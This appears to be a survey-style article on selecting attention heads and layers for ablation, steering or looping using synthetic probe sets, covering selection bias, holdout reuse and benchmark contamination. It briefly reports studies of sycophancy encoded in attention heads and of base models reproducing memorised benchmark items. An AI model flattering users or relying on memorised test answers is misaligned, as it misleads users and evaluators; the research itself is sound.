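# Choosing model interventions on synthetic data: do the choices hold on real datasets?

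## Choosing model components on generated inputs

Researchers can change how a large neural network behaves without retraining it. They can switch off one of its parts, push that part's activity in a chosen direction, or run the part twice. Such a change is called an intervention, and the part it acts on is called a component. A component can be a layer, an attention head, a single weight or a learned feature. Some teams intervene to find out how a model does something, such as counting objects, and others to improve its score. Both have to choose a component from hundreds or thousands, so they try candidates on a set of inputs, score each candidate and keep the best. This set of inputs is the probe set, which papers also call the discovery set or calibration set.

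The benchmark on which a team will later report its result is the most convenient probe set but a poor one, because a component chosen for doing well on the test questions will tend to do well on them again. The team can instead use a program or another model to generate questions that resemble the benchmark's but share none of its images, wording or answers, and choose on this synthetic probe set alone. The remaining question is transfer, meaning how far the chosen intervention's effect on the probe set also appears on real data.

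### Layers, heads and interventions

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each, called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the model as a stack of layers that each add two things to the stream. An attention block adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on each token by itself. Because the blocks add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a researcher can delete or alter one addition and still run the rest of the model.

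The attention block consists of many parallel heads. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. The image is represented as a sequence of tokens, which the heads can process much as they process word tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model of this type, has 784 heads. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) scored all of them on generated images of black dots and marked 43 as important for counting.

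Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set a head's output to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so many researchers substitute the head's average output over a set of inputs. The head then still contributes a typical output, but one that carries no information about the current input. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) takes the average over 80 items and uses zero ablation as a check. If the score drops, the model was using the head. Sometimes the score rises, and *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) studies layers in vision-language models that interfere with a task. Ablation searches are simple but slow, because every candidate needs its own run through the data.

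Steering usually adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activity vector *z*, giving *z* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average activity on inputs that show some behaviour minus the average on inputs that do not. Steering can also act on attention weights. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) doubled the weights on image tokens and rescaled each row to sum to one. Steering too strongly can make the model fail. When they cut off nearly all attention to anything but the image, in every layer, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell to zero.

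Attention knockout, which blocks attention to the image, is a narrower operation. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) add minus infinity to the attention scores between chosen tokens and the image tokens, which makes the corresponding attention weights exactly zero, and then measure how much accuracy drops. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from a drop of zero, because other tokens may already hold what the model took from the image, and other routes may compensate.

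A layer can also run more than once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition usually lowers scores, and they explain why: the later layers learned to work with the output of one pass. Their remedy is to take smaller steps. If *g* is the block and *K* the number of passes, each pass computes

*x*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*K*) *x*ₖ + (1/*K*) *g*(*x*ₖ),

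so that *K* passes together travel about as far as one ordinary pass. With variants of this rule they gained 2.64 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The choice of layers matters a good deal. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two damped passes through four middle layers raised a 16-task average by 0.55 points, six layers lowered it by 0.82, and all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

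Nobody can tell from a model's architecture which layers are worth repeating. According to *CircuitProbe* (2026), they are layers 7–9 in one 32-billion-parameter model and 12–14 in a 24-billion-parameter one, with no known link to depth, width or training data. In its own tests, however, repetition helped models under 3 billion parameters and harmed those of 7 billion and above. People therefore have to search for the right layers, which requires a probe set.

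### A counting example from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a team wants a vision-language model to do better on a benchmark of 1,000 photographs, each with a question such as "How many dogs are in the picture?" and four options, A to D. The model has 784 attention heads. It gets 580 questions right, or 58.0%.

The team writes a program that scatters coloured shapes over a plain background and records how many it placed, so the team has the correct count for every image. The program also writes 400 questions in the benchmark's template, with four lettered options and the same instruction to answer with a letter. The unmodified model gets 61.0% of them right. The team then ablates each of the model's 784 heads in turn, restoring each one before ablating the next, and runs all 400 questions each time, for a total of 313,600 answers. Most ablations barely change the score and a few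 ruin the model's counting, but one, of head 11 in layer 19, raises the score to 66.0%.

The team keeps that ablation and makes no further changes to the choice of head, the ablation method, the prompt or the scoring rule. It then runs the benchmark once. The altered model answers 594 questions correctly, or 59.4%.

The gain shrank from 5 points to 1.4, partly because of luck. With 784 candidates, a few will score well on 400 questions by chance, and the winner is likely to be one of them. This inflation of a winner's score on the data used to pick it is called selection bias, and its size depends on the number of candidates and questions. It affects the 66.0% but not the 59.4%, though the 1.4-point gain is 14 extra right answers, which could also be due to chance. The rest of the shrinkage may come from the change of subject from coloured shapes to dogs.

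Before crediting the search with any gain, the team should also run a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly drawn components, with the same number in each layer as the chosen ones. In this case, the team would ablate a random other head in layer 19 and repeat the draw perhaps twenty times. If a random head from that layer also gives a gain of about a point, head 11 is no better than a random choice.

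It also matters that the team uses the benchmark only once. If the team dislikes its 59.4% result and goes back to test the runner-up head on the same benchmark, it is using the benchmark to choose a head, so the benchmark has become part of the probe set.

*ObserverBench* (2026) follows this sequence. It ranks 784 heads by where their attention goes, ablates only the top 32 on a bank of prompts set aside for selection, and keeps eight. It then tests those eight on 256 separate prompts, against control heads from the same layers. The controls are picked for their similar attention and output size, rather than drawn at random as in a matched random control. Ablating the eight selected heads cut the model's margin between candidate answers much more than ablating the controls did.

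### Format and content

The program in the example copied the benchmark's format (the template, answer options, layout and type of task) and replaced its content (the particular images, wording, facts and answers).

Both the format and the content of an input affect what a model does. Che and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same counting question about three sets of generated pictures, changing only the object's name. It counted correctly on 73.2% of the images with black dots, 70.3% of those with coloured polygons and 88.8% of the photorealistic ones. With the format fixed, content alone changed the score by more than 18 points, and the model did worse on the plainer pictures.

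Osaka and colleagues varied the form of the response instead. When the model answered directly, blocking its access to the image during the answer did not reduce accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same block reduced accuracy. They found this on both drawn scenes and photographs. A search that uses one form of answer may therefore find connections that matter much less for another.

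That is a good reason to copy the benchmark's format, but a shared format causes leakage, meaning that information about the test items influences the choice of intervention, even when every image is new. To address this, *Deneb-Vritra* ranks its heads on one group of templates and reports the results on held-out templates separately.

The team could have chosen the head on 300 of the 1,000 benchmark questions and tested it on the other 700, instead of using a program to generate questions. Held-out real questions have real photographs, real clutter and any habits of the benchmark's writers. But choosing on them leaves less data for testing, and the head may have been selected because of those habits. Generated questions take very little effort to produce and come with exact answers, but somebody had to guess which features of the real questions to imitate.

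### Three questions that get run together

The claim "we chose the head on synthetic data, so the result is sound" can mean three different things, and evidence for one barely supports the others.

Choosing a model component on generated questions may keep the reported test score free of selection bias. If no test question influenced the choice, directly or through a leak, the chosen component's luck on the probe set does not inflate its test score. Choosing on held-out real questions, or picking a head at random, would also meet this condition.

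It may mean that the chosen component is a good choice for the real data, which bookkeeping cannot establish. The 59.4% in the example is a valid figure for head 11, but another head might have given 62% on photographs and been missed because it responds to fur, shadow and overlap, which the program did not draw. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about methods that rank components by their activity: if the data do not elicit the behaviour, the relevant components stay inactive. To judge the choice, the team needs to compare head 11 with random heads and, better, with heads chosen on real questions.

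It may also mean that the benchmark represents the wider task, which doesn't depend on the choice of probe set. *DatBench* (2026), from DatologyAI, gives reasons to doubt vision-language benchmarks in general. Multiple-choice questions reward guessing. In some evaluations, up to 70% of the questions can be answered without the image, and in certain datasets, up to 42% of the examples are mislabeled or ambiguous. An intervention could produce an unbiased gain of 1.5 points on such a benchmark by making the model better at guessing.

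### Inference-Time Intervention

Choosing heads by a score and then intervening on them predates the current interest in generated data. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and much-copied method, meant to make the language model LLaMA-7B give more truthful answers. It used real benchmark questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to catch common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, and pairing questions with answers gave 5,918 examples labelled true or false.

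To select heads, they fed each question-answer pair to the model and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained an activation classifier, a small classifier that used the head's output to tell true answers from false ones. (Papers usually call this a "probe", which is unrelated to a probe set.) They trained the classifiers on four fifths of the examples and ranked the heads by classifier accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads did no better than chance. The best one, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

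They then steered the top 48 heads. At every token the model generates, the method shifts each head's output along that head's "truthful" direction by α times the usual spread of activity in that direction. The direction that worked best ran from the average activity on false answers to the average on true ones.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by declining to answer. Steering the selected heads raised it from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering along random directions gave 31.2%, and steering all heads gave 35.4%, so selecting heads contributed to the gain. But the ranking measures how well a classifier can tell true answers from false ones using a head's activations, not whether the head affects the answer. Steering along the direction the classifier had learned reached only 34.8%, which may reflect this difference.

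Li and colleagues were careful about selection bias by the standards of the time. They split the questions in half, chose heads and directions on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. They chose the number of heads and the steering strength with a sweep over 81 questions from the same benchmark. Those questions also appear in the test halves, so a little information leaks from selection into testing. Li and colleagues acknowledged that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truthfulness, the avoidance of common misconceptions. They also applied the intervention, unchanged, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam.

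*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) still uses this selection step. It trains a classifier on every head of a Gemma-3 model to find where the model encodes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, scores well, and the paper proposes steering those.

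## What statistics guarantees when selection and test data are separate

The team in the counting example measured a gain of 5 points on its probe set and 1.4 points on the benchmark. We can calculate with simple arithmetic how much of the 5-point gain could have come from chance alone.

### How much a winner gains by luck

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and ablating any one of them turns 10% of the answers from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, so it has no true effect on accuracy. On a single question, the score changes by +1 with probability 0.1, by −1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise not at all. This change has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.2. Over *n* questions, the measured gain has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.2/*n*), which is 10 percentage points for 20 questions and 2.2 for 400.

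A layer named in advance would show a gain of zero on average. But the team keeps the best of 32, and the largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The winning layer therefore appears to gain about 21 points on 20 questions and about 4.6 points on 400, though it does nothing. Probe sets of that smaller size do occur, since researchers have chosen layers to remove on 10 to 20 questions. (The normal curve fits only roughly there, because each answer is worth five points.)

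In practice, the layers' scores are correlated because all 32 ablations are tested on the same questions, and an answer the model is unsure about may flip under almost any disturbance. This shared noise raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which layer scores highest. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the expected bias on 400 questions is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 4.6 points to about 3.3. If all the ablations flipped exactly the same answers, there would be no bias.

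Searching over 1,000 heads increases the winner's chance gain, though by less than one might expect from the number of heads. The best of 1,000 independent draws lies about 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so with the same rate of flips the winner would gain about 7.2 points by chance on 400 questions. However, ablating a single head usually disturbs the model less than ablating a whole layer. If each ablation flips only 2% of the answers in each direction, the gain drops to 3.2 points.

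In the counting example, chance could account for head 11's entire gain on the probe set. With 784 independent heads, 400 questions and 5% of the answers flipping each way, the best head would gain 5.0 points on average even if all of them were useless, the same as head 11 gained.

The bias is small when one component is truly far better than the rest, because that component is then selected regardless of the noise. Large bias is a danger in searches where hundreds of candidates have effects close to zero.

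### Why a separate test set removes the bias

When the team ablates component *c*, the score on question *q* changes by *d*(*c*, *q*). The true gain, *G*(*c*), is the average of *d*(*c*, *q*) over the whole population of questions from which the benchmark is drawn. The team chooses a component *ĉ* on its probe set and measures the gain from ablating *ĉ* on *n* test questions, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ.

Suppose the choice falls on head 11. If the choice was independent of the test questions, the news that head 11 won carries no information about which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Each of them is still an ordinary draw from the population, and its expected change under the ablation is *G*(head 11). The average of *n* such changes has the same expectation. In symbols,

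E[ (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*ĉ*, *q*ᵢ) | *ĉ* = *c* ] = (1/*n*) Σ E[ *d*(*c*, *q*ᵢ) ] = *G*(*c*).

The measured test gain is thus an unbiased estimate of the chosen component's true gain. The first equality fails on the probe set. Head 11 won there partly because the set contained questions that suited it, so once we know that it won, we can no longer treat those questions as ordinary random draws.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the probe set, so it would hold even if the probe questions were nonsense. The team also doesn't have to correct its test result for having tried 784 heads. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *The reusable holdout* that standard statistical procedures are safe on a holdout set (data kept aside for checking) that is independent of the statistic being tested. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes the opposite case,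 called double dipping, where analysts use the same data to pick a question and to answer it. Ordinary t-tests and confidence intervals then lose their guarantees.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If ablating head 11 flips about a tenth of the 1,000 benchmark answers in total, the standard error of the gain is about 1 point, and the 95% interval around a gain of 1.4 points runs from about −0.6 to 3.4. The matched random control also needs independent data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) requires the top components to beat the random set on an independent subset.

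### Circular analysis in brain scans and gene data

Neuroscientists have often failed to keep selection and testing separate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in up to about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers commonly select the interesting ones for closer analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found that 42% contained at least one analysis in which the selection was not independent of the result.

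They also showed how much selecting on the test data can inflate accuracy. In the experiment they analyzed, people looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, they got equivalent results.

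The researchers split the data only after using the test runs to help choose the voxels. When they instead selected voxels on data independent of the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the spurious result for the task had looked as good as the true one for the type of object. With independent selection, the task could no longer be decoded, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

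Stricter selection doesn't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and silent under D. They located it by its A-minus-D difference, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside the region on the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, they found a difference significant at the 5% level, though none existed. So even when a search finds a component that matters, an estimate of its effect from the same data will be distorted. The solution is to define the region on one scan and measure it on another, or to define it on the odd-numbered runs and measure it on the even-numbered ones. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of the papers they counted were wrong, since many of the distortions may have been small.

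Cancer researchers had met the problem some years earlier, when they tried to tell tumours from healthy tissue by the activity of a few genes. They had thousands of genes to choose from and only dozens of samples. Several groups reported error rates near zero with two or three genes. They measured the error by cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the data for testing, training on the rest, and repeating until every sample has been tested. But they had already picked the genes using all the samples, including those later set aside for testing.

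Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated one such analysis on 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes. With three genes, the usual cross-validated error was 6.5%, while estimates corrected for selection were around 15%. They then shuffled the tumour and healthy labels at random, so no gene carried information about them. The uncorrected error was still close to zero with 128 selected genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, the estimated error rose to 40–45%, as expected from guessing.

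Ambroise and McLachlan warn that each round will generally select a different set of genes, with only a few in common. The corrected error is therefore an estimate for the whole procedure of selecting genes and training, not for any particular list of genes. Similarly, Li and colleagues chose heads separately on each half of TruthfulQA, so their score averages results from two sets of heads. A team that instead chooses one head on a synthetic probe set and tests it on the full benchmark gets an estimate for that head.

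### What an unrepresentative probe set can cost

Suppose the drawings in the probe set cause a confusion that photographs don't, say between overlapping outlines of the same colour, and head A is responsible for it. The true effect of ablating head A is a gain of 5 points on the drawings and nothing on the photographs. Ablating head B adds 1 point on the drawings and 3 on the photographs. However many drawings the team generates, it will choose head A. The guarantee still holds, because the benchmark will correctly show a gain of about zero, but the team will miss the 3 points it could have gained by ablating head B.

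How much can a team lose this way? For each component *c*, let *R*(*c*) be its true gain on real data, *S*(*c*) its true gain on an endless supply of generated questions, and *Ŝ*(*c*) the gain measured on the probe set. Two quantities matter:

- *a* is the largest sampling error on the probe set, the maximum over components of |*Ŝ*(*c*) − *S*(*c*)|.
- *b* is the largest mismatch between the two kinds of data, the maximum over components of |*S*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)|.

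For every component, the measured synthetic gain then lies within *a* + *b* of the true real gain. Let *ĉ* be the component with the best measured gain, and *c*\* the one with the best true gain on real data. Then

*R*(*ĉ*) ≥ *Ŝ*(*ĉ*) − (*a* + *b*) ≥ *Ŝ*(*c*\*) − (*a* + *b*) ≥ *R*(*c*\*) − 2(*a* + *b*).

The middle step holds because *ĉ* did best on the probe set. The outer steps each lose at most *a* + *b*, so the team loses at most 2(*a* + *b*) by choosing *ĉ* instead of the best available component. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the probe set overstates the chosen component's performance and understates the best one's, each by the full *a* + *b*.

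More generated data shrinks *a*. With 784 independent heads and 5% of the answers flipping each way, the largest error in either direction is about 5.3 points on 400 questions and about 0.5 points on 40,000. The larger search takes more computing time, since it needs more than 31 million answers. More data from the same generator doesn't change *b*, because *b* compares true averages, which only a different generator can change.

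Held-out real questions from the same source as the test questions have a *b* of zero, but they are scarce, and with 300 of them *a* would be about 6 points. On the bound alone, 40,000 drawings are a better choice than 300 real questions as long as *b* for the drawings stays below roughly 5.6 points. But nobody knows *b* beforehand, and to measure it, a team would have to run the candidate components on many real questions, which the drawings were generated partly to avoid.

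The bound is often much larger than the actual loss. In the example with heads A and B, it allows a loss of 10 points, but the actual loss was 3. It also counts harmless mismatches. If every ablation gained exactly 4 points more on drawings than on photographs, *b* would be 4, yet the components would rank the same on both and the team would choose correctly. A mismatch can cause a loss only if it differs between components, and experiments are needed to find out how common that is.

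### Going back to the test set

The proof that the test score is unbiased assumes that the choice is independent of the test questions. A team can break that assumption without reading any of the questions. Suppose it sees the 59.4%, decides that the coloured shapes were too plain, adds shadows and textures to the generator, searches again and tests the new winner. It then tries a different intervention strength, and then three heads instead of one. Every question in every probe set is new, but the team used the benchmark scores to choose the generator, the strength and the number of heads. Its choice therefore depends on the test questions, as it would if the team went back to test the runner-up head.

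By the earlier arithmetic, if ten such revisions each produce a useless head that flips 5% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the best of the ten will gain about 1.5 points on 1,000 questions by luck. That is slightly more than the team's gain of 1.4 points in the example.

Reusing test data does more harm when a team combines many small findings. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training samples and 10,000 holdout samples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those whose correlation the holdout confirmed, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. A team follows the same procedure if it checks each promising head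 on the benchmark, ablates all the heads that pass together, and reports the score on that benchmark.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes its average on the training data and on the holdout. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added to it, the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, it stops answering altogether. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that keeps any single data point from noticeably affecting what the analyst sees.

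Under this regime, the number of questions an analyst asks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, even if each question depends on earlier answers, as long as the number that fail the check grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit on failures as a limitation of the method and proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no.

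The training data need not come from the same source as the holdout. The technical companion, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), proves the guarantee for any additional dataset used as the training data, which would include a synthetic probe set. The mismatch *b* still matters, because a head whose gain on drawings is far from its gain on photographs will tend to fail the check and use up the budget.

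This result is mostly of theoretical interest for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The theorem's formula requires about a million holdout items even for ten queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one failure. The proven constants are very cautious, and the algorithm worked with 10,000 items in the simulation. But the threshold there was 4 points, so the algorithm could not have distinguished a gain of 1.4 points from no gain. A team with a small benchmark is better off making all its choices first and running the test once, or keeping a second real test set untouched for the final version.

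In practice, moderate reuse of test data often does little harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares tuning the training settings on separate validation data with tuning them on the test set, using 36,000 models trained on five small benchmarks. Each search tried 30 configurations. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but on the three reported in most detail, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. In 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, tuning on the test set brought no gain, almost always because both methods picked the same configuration. The ranking of the models barely changed.

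That is somewhat reassuring, but a search over components is a harder case. Training settings such as the learning rate can make a large true difference, so the same setting tends to score best on both sets. When several hundred heads have effects near zero, chance has much more influence on which one scores best. Variation between training runs is also the wrong standard for judging an intervention on one fixed model, where the whole claim may depend on a difference of a point or two.

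How well a test set holds up under repeated use also depends on the feedback developers receive. Blum and Hardt's well-known explanation for the durability of benchmarks is that developers mainly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveals little about the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria at once. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required size grows much faster, with the square root of the number of submissions.

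Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final entry was a false winner in 49% of trials on average: it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. A team that adjusts its generator while watching separate scores for counting, reading and spatial questions also gets task-by-task feedback, though on a much smaller scale.

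### Test sets made again from scratch

Researchers can test directly whether a field has overfitted to particular test items by making a new test set the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had guided research for about a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

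The most recent models, which had been tuned the most, lost the least accuracy on the new images. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

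Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, a statistical bias in how the new ImageNet set had been matched to the old one for quality. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Recht and colleagues took great care to copy the original procedure, yet accuracy on their new data was more than 10 points lower. Accuracy on a synthetic probe set of shapes scattered over a plain background is therefore very unlikely to match accuracy on a real benchmark. But the ranking of the models stayed the same, and a team choosing a component needs only the ranking. This is limited reassurance for choosing between heads, because the models in that study differed from one another by tens of points, and heads may differ by one or two.

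For language models, newer evidence casts more doubt on old test sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart to the widely used GSM8K problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that the problems had been in their training data.

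*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewriting of test problems. A language model turns each existing problem into a template, a generator of valid values and a program that computes the answer, so that code can produce any number of new versions. On new versions of the AIME 2024 competition problems, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. Scores barely changed on rewritten versions of GSM8K, which is widely circulated but easy for these models, or Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely circulated. Cheng and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with the particular problems and not to the rewriting.

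Some models have memorized the tests used to evaluate them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models (models without later training as assistants) keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other questions from the same test that were not in its input, including 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions and 85% of the OpenBookQA science questions with their answers. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four, but counting the leaked items as wrong lowered it to 68.6, the lowest.

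A separate probe set does not protect against the model having seen the test items in training, because that happened before anyone chose a component. The choice may be independent of the benchmark, and the measured gain is then a fair estimate for questions the model has memorised, but the gain on new questions could be quite different. An ablation that disrupts recall would look like damage to reasoning, and one that improves reasoning might show no gain on questions the model already answers from memory.

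## Experiments that vary the probe set: which heads are found

Researchers can measure how often changing the probe set changes which components they pick by repeating a search, changing one thing each time, and comparing the resulting lists. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) did this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers of 32 heads). They built their variations from two earlier searches for heads that attend to the right part of an image.

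### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, joined six consecutive panels from a published comic into a strip and asked the model what was happening in each panel, one at a time from left to right. For each question, they recorded how much attention every head sent from the last token of the prompt to that panel. They averaged this over the six questions and 500 strips, and called the 100 heads with the highest averages "gaze heads".

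They then steered these 100 heads by forcing them to put all their image attention on one panel while asking the model for the main event of the whole strip. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Steering all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the model then produced mostly junk, which counted as a miss.

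Gandikota and Bau searched for heads on real pictures, but the strips in this test came from an image generator. They also tested the heads on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They steered the heads to the box around one object and asked the model what the main object in that part of the image was. The model named the right object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they steered random heads. The heads chosen on comics therefore also worked on photographs, though less well for small objects (61.7%) than for large ones (80.3%).

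The 83.1% is the highest result in each of three sweeps on the test strips, which varied the number of heads, the steering strength and the wording of the question. One other wording gave only 64.7%. Selection bias therefore probably inflates the 83.1% somewhat, but far too little to explain a gap of almost 70 points.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used photographs from the start. In their task, from the RefCOCO benchmark, the model reads a description of one object and writes the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by the attention it sent to the inside of the correct box while the model wrote its answer, averaged over 200 examples. They called the 20 highest-scoring heads "visual retrieval heads".

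They ablated these heads, setting their outputs to zero, instead of steering them. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on the remaining RefCOCO examples fell from 91.3% to 20.4%, while ablating 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. When a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made errors after ablation, it still wrote well-formed boxes but put them in the wrong places, so the ablation had not simply broken its ability to produce an answer.

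The heads also mattered on seven benchmarks that do not ask for boxes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablating them lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 74.5% on CountBenchQA, a counting benchmark, and from 66.5% to 43.0% on MathVista, which has mathematical diagrams. On Spatial457, which consists of computer-rendered scenes, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 36.9%. Ablating random heads changed none of the seven scores by more than five points.

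Both teams reported a small set of heads that help the model attend to the right part of the input, but one team steered its heads and the other ablated them. Kadir and Sonntag compared the top 20 heads from the gaze-head search with the top 20 from a version of the retrieval-head search and found only two heads on both lists.

### Twelve versions of one search

Both searches reward a head for sending attention to the correct region, so Kadir and Sonntag could write them as one formula. The score of a head is

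*M* = E[ (1/|*Q*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ],

where *i* runs over the tokens in *Q* and *j* over the tokens in *T*. *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives to token *j* when it processes token *i*. *T* contains the image tokens of the correct region, and *Q* contains the tokens whose attention the researchers read, which they call the attention source. E is the average over all examples. Suppose *Q* has two tokens, and the head sends 30% of its attention from one of them to the correct region and 50% from the other. Its score on that example is 0.4.

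Anyone who uses this formula has to make three choices, and Kadir and Sonntag tried every combination of the options that the two earlier teams had used:

- **The query.** An ordinal query asks about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?"). A referring query names an object ("Find the truck").
- **The attention source.** They read attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the query itself, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
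- **The pictures.** They used comic panels or COCO photographs, in both cases arranged as strips of six.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the search, each with 400 strips. Gandikota and Bau's version uses ordinal queries and the last token. The version that Park, Choi and colleagues prefer uses referring queries and the answer tokens.

The pictures are content, and the type of query is mostly format. The attention source is part of the scoring rule, so it is neither content nor format. A team would have to choose an attention source whatever data it used.

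### How much the list of heads changes

Two sets of 100 heads drawn at random from 1,152 would share 100 × 100 / 1,152, or about 8.7 heads, on average. Gaze heads cluster in layers 20 to 28, so a larger overlap than this is easy to reach. Two random sets drawn only from the 288 heads in those nine layers would share about 35.

Kadir and Sonntag first measured how much the list changes by chance. They split the strips for each version into two random halves and ran the search on each half. The two top-100 lists shared 96 to 99 heads. When they changed the pictures, the lists shared a median of 84 heads (range 78–91). When they changed the type of query, the median was 55 (35–79), and when they changed the attention source, it was 49 (36–79). These comparisons leave out the versions that combine ordinal queries with answer tokens.

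The last two medians hide a pattern that the individual pairs make clear:

| Change | Held fixed | Shared heads, comics | Shared heads, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal to referring query | Last token | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| Ordinal to referring query | Query tokens | 78.8 | 72.8 |
| Last token to query tokens | Ordinal query | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Last token to query tokens | Referring query | 45.5 | 46.6 |
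| Last token to answer tokens | Referring query | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Query tokens to answer tokens | Referring query | 79.1 | 69.8 |

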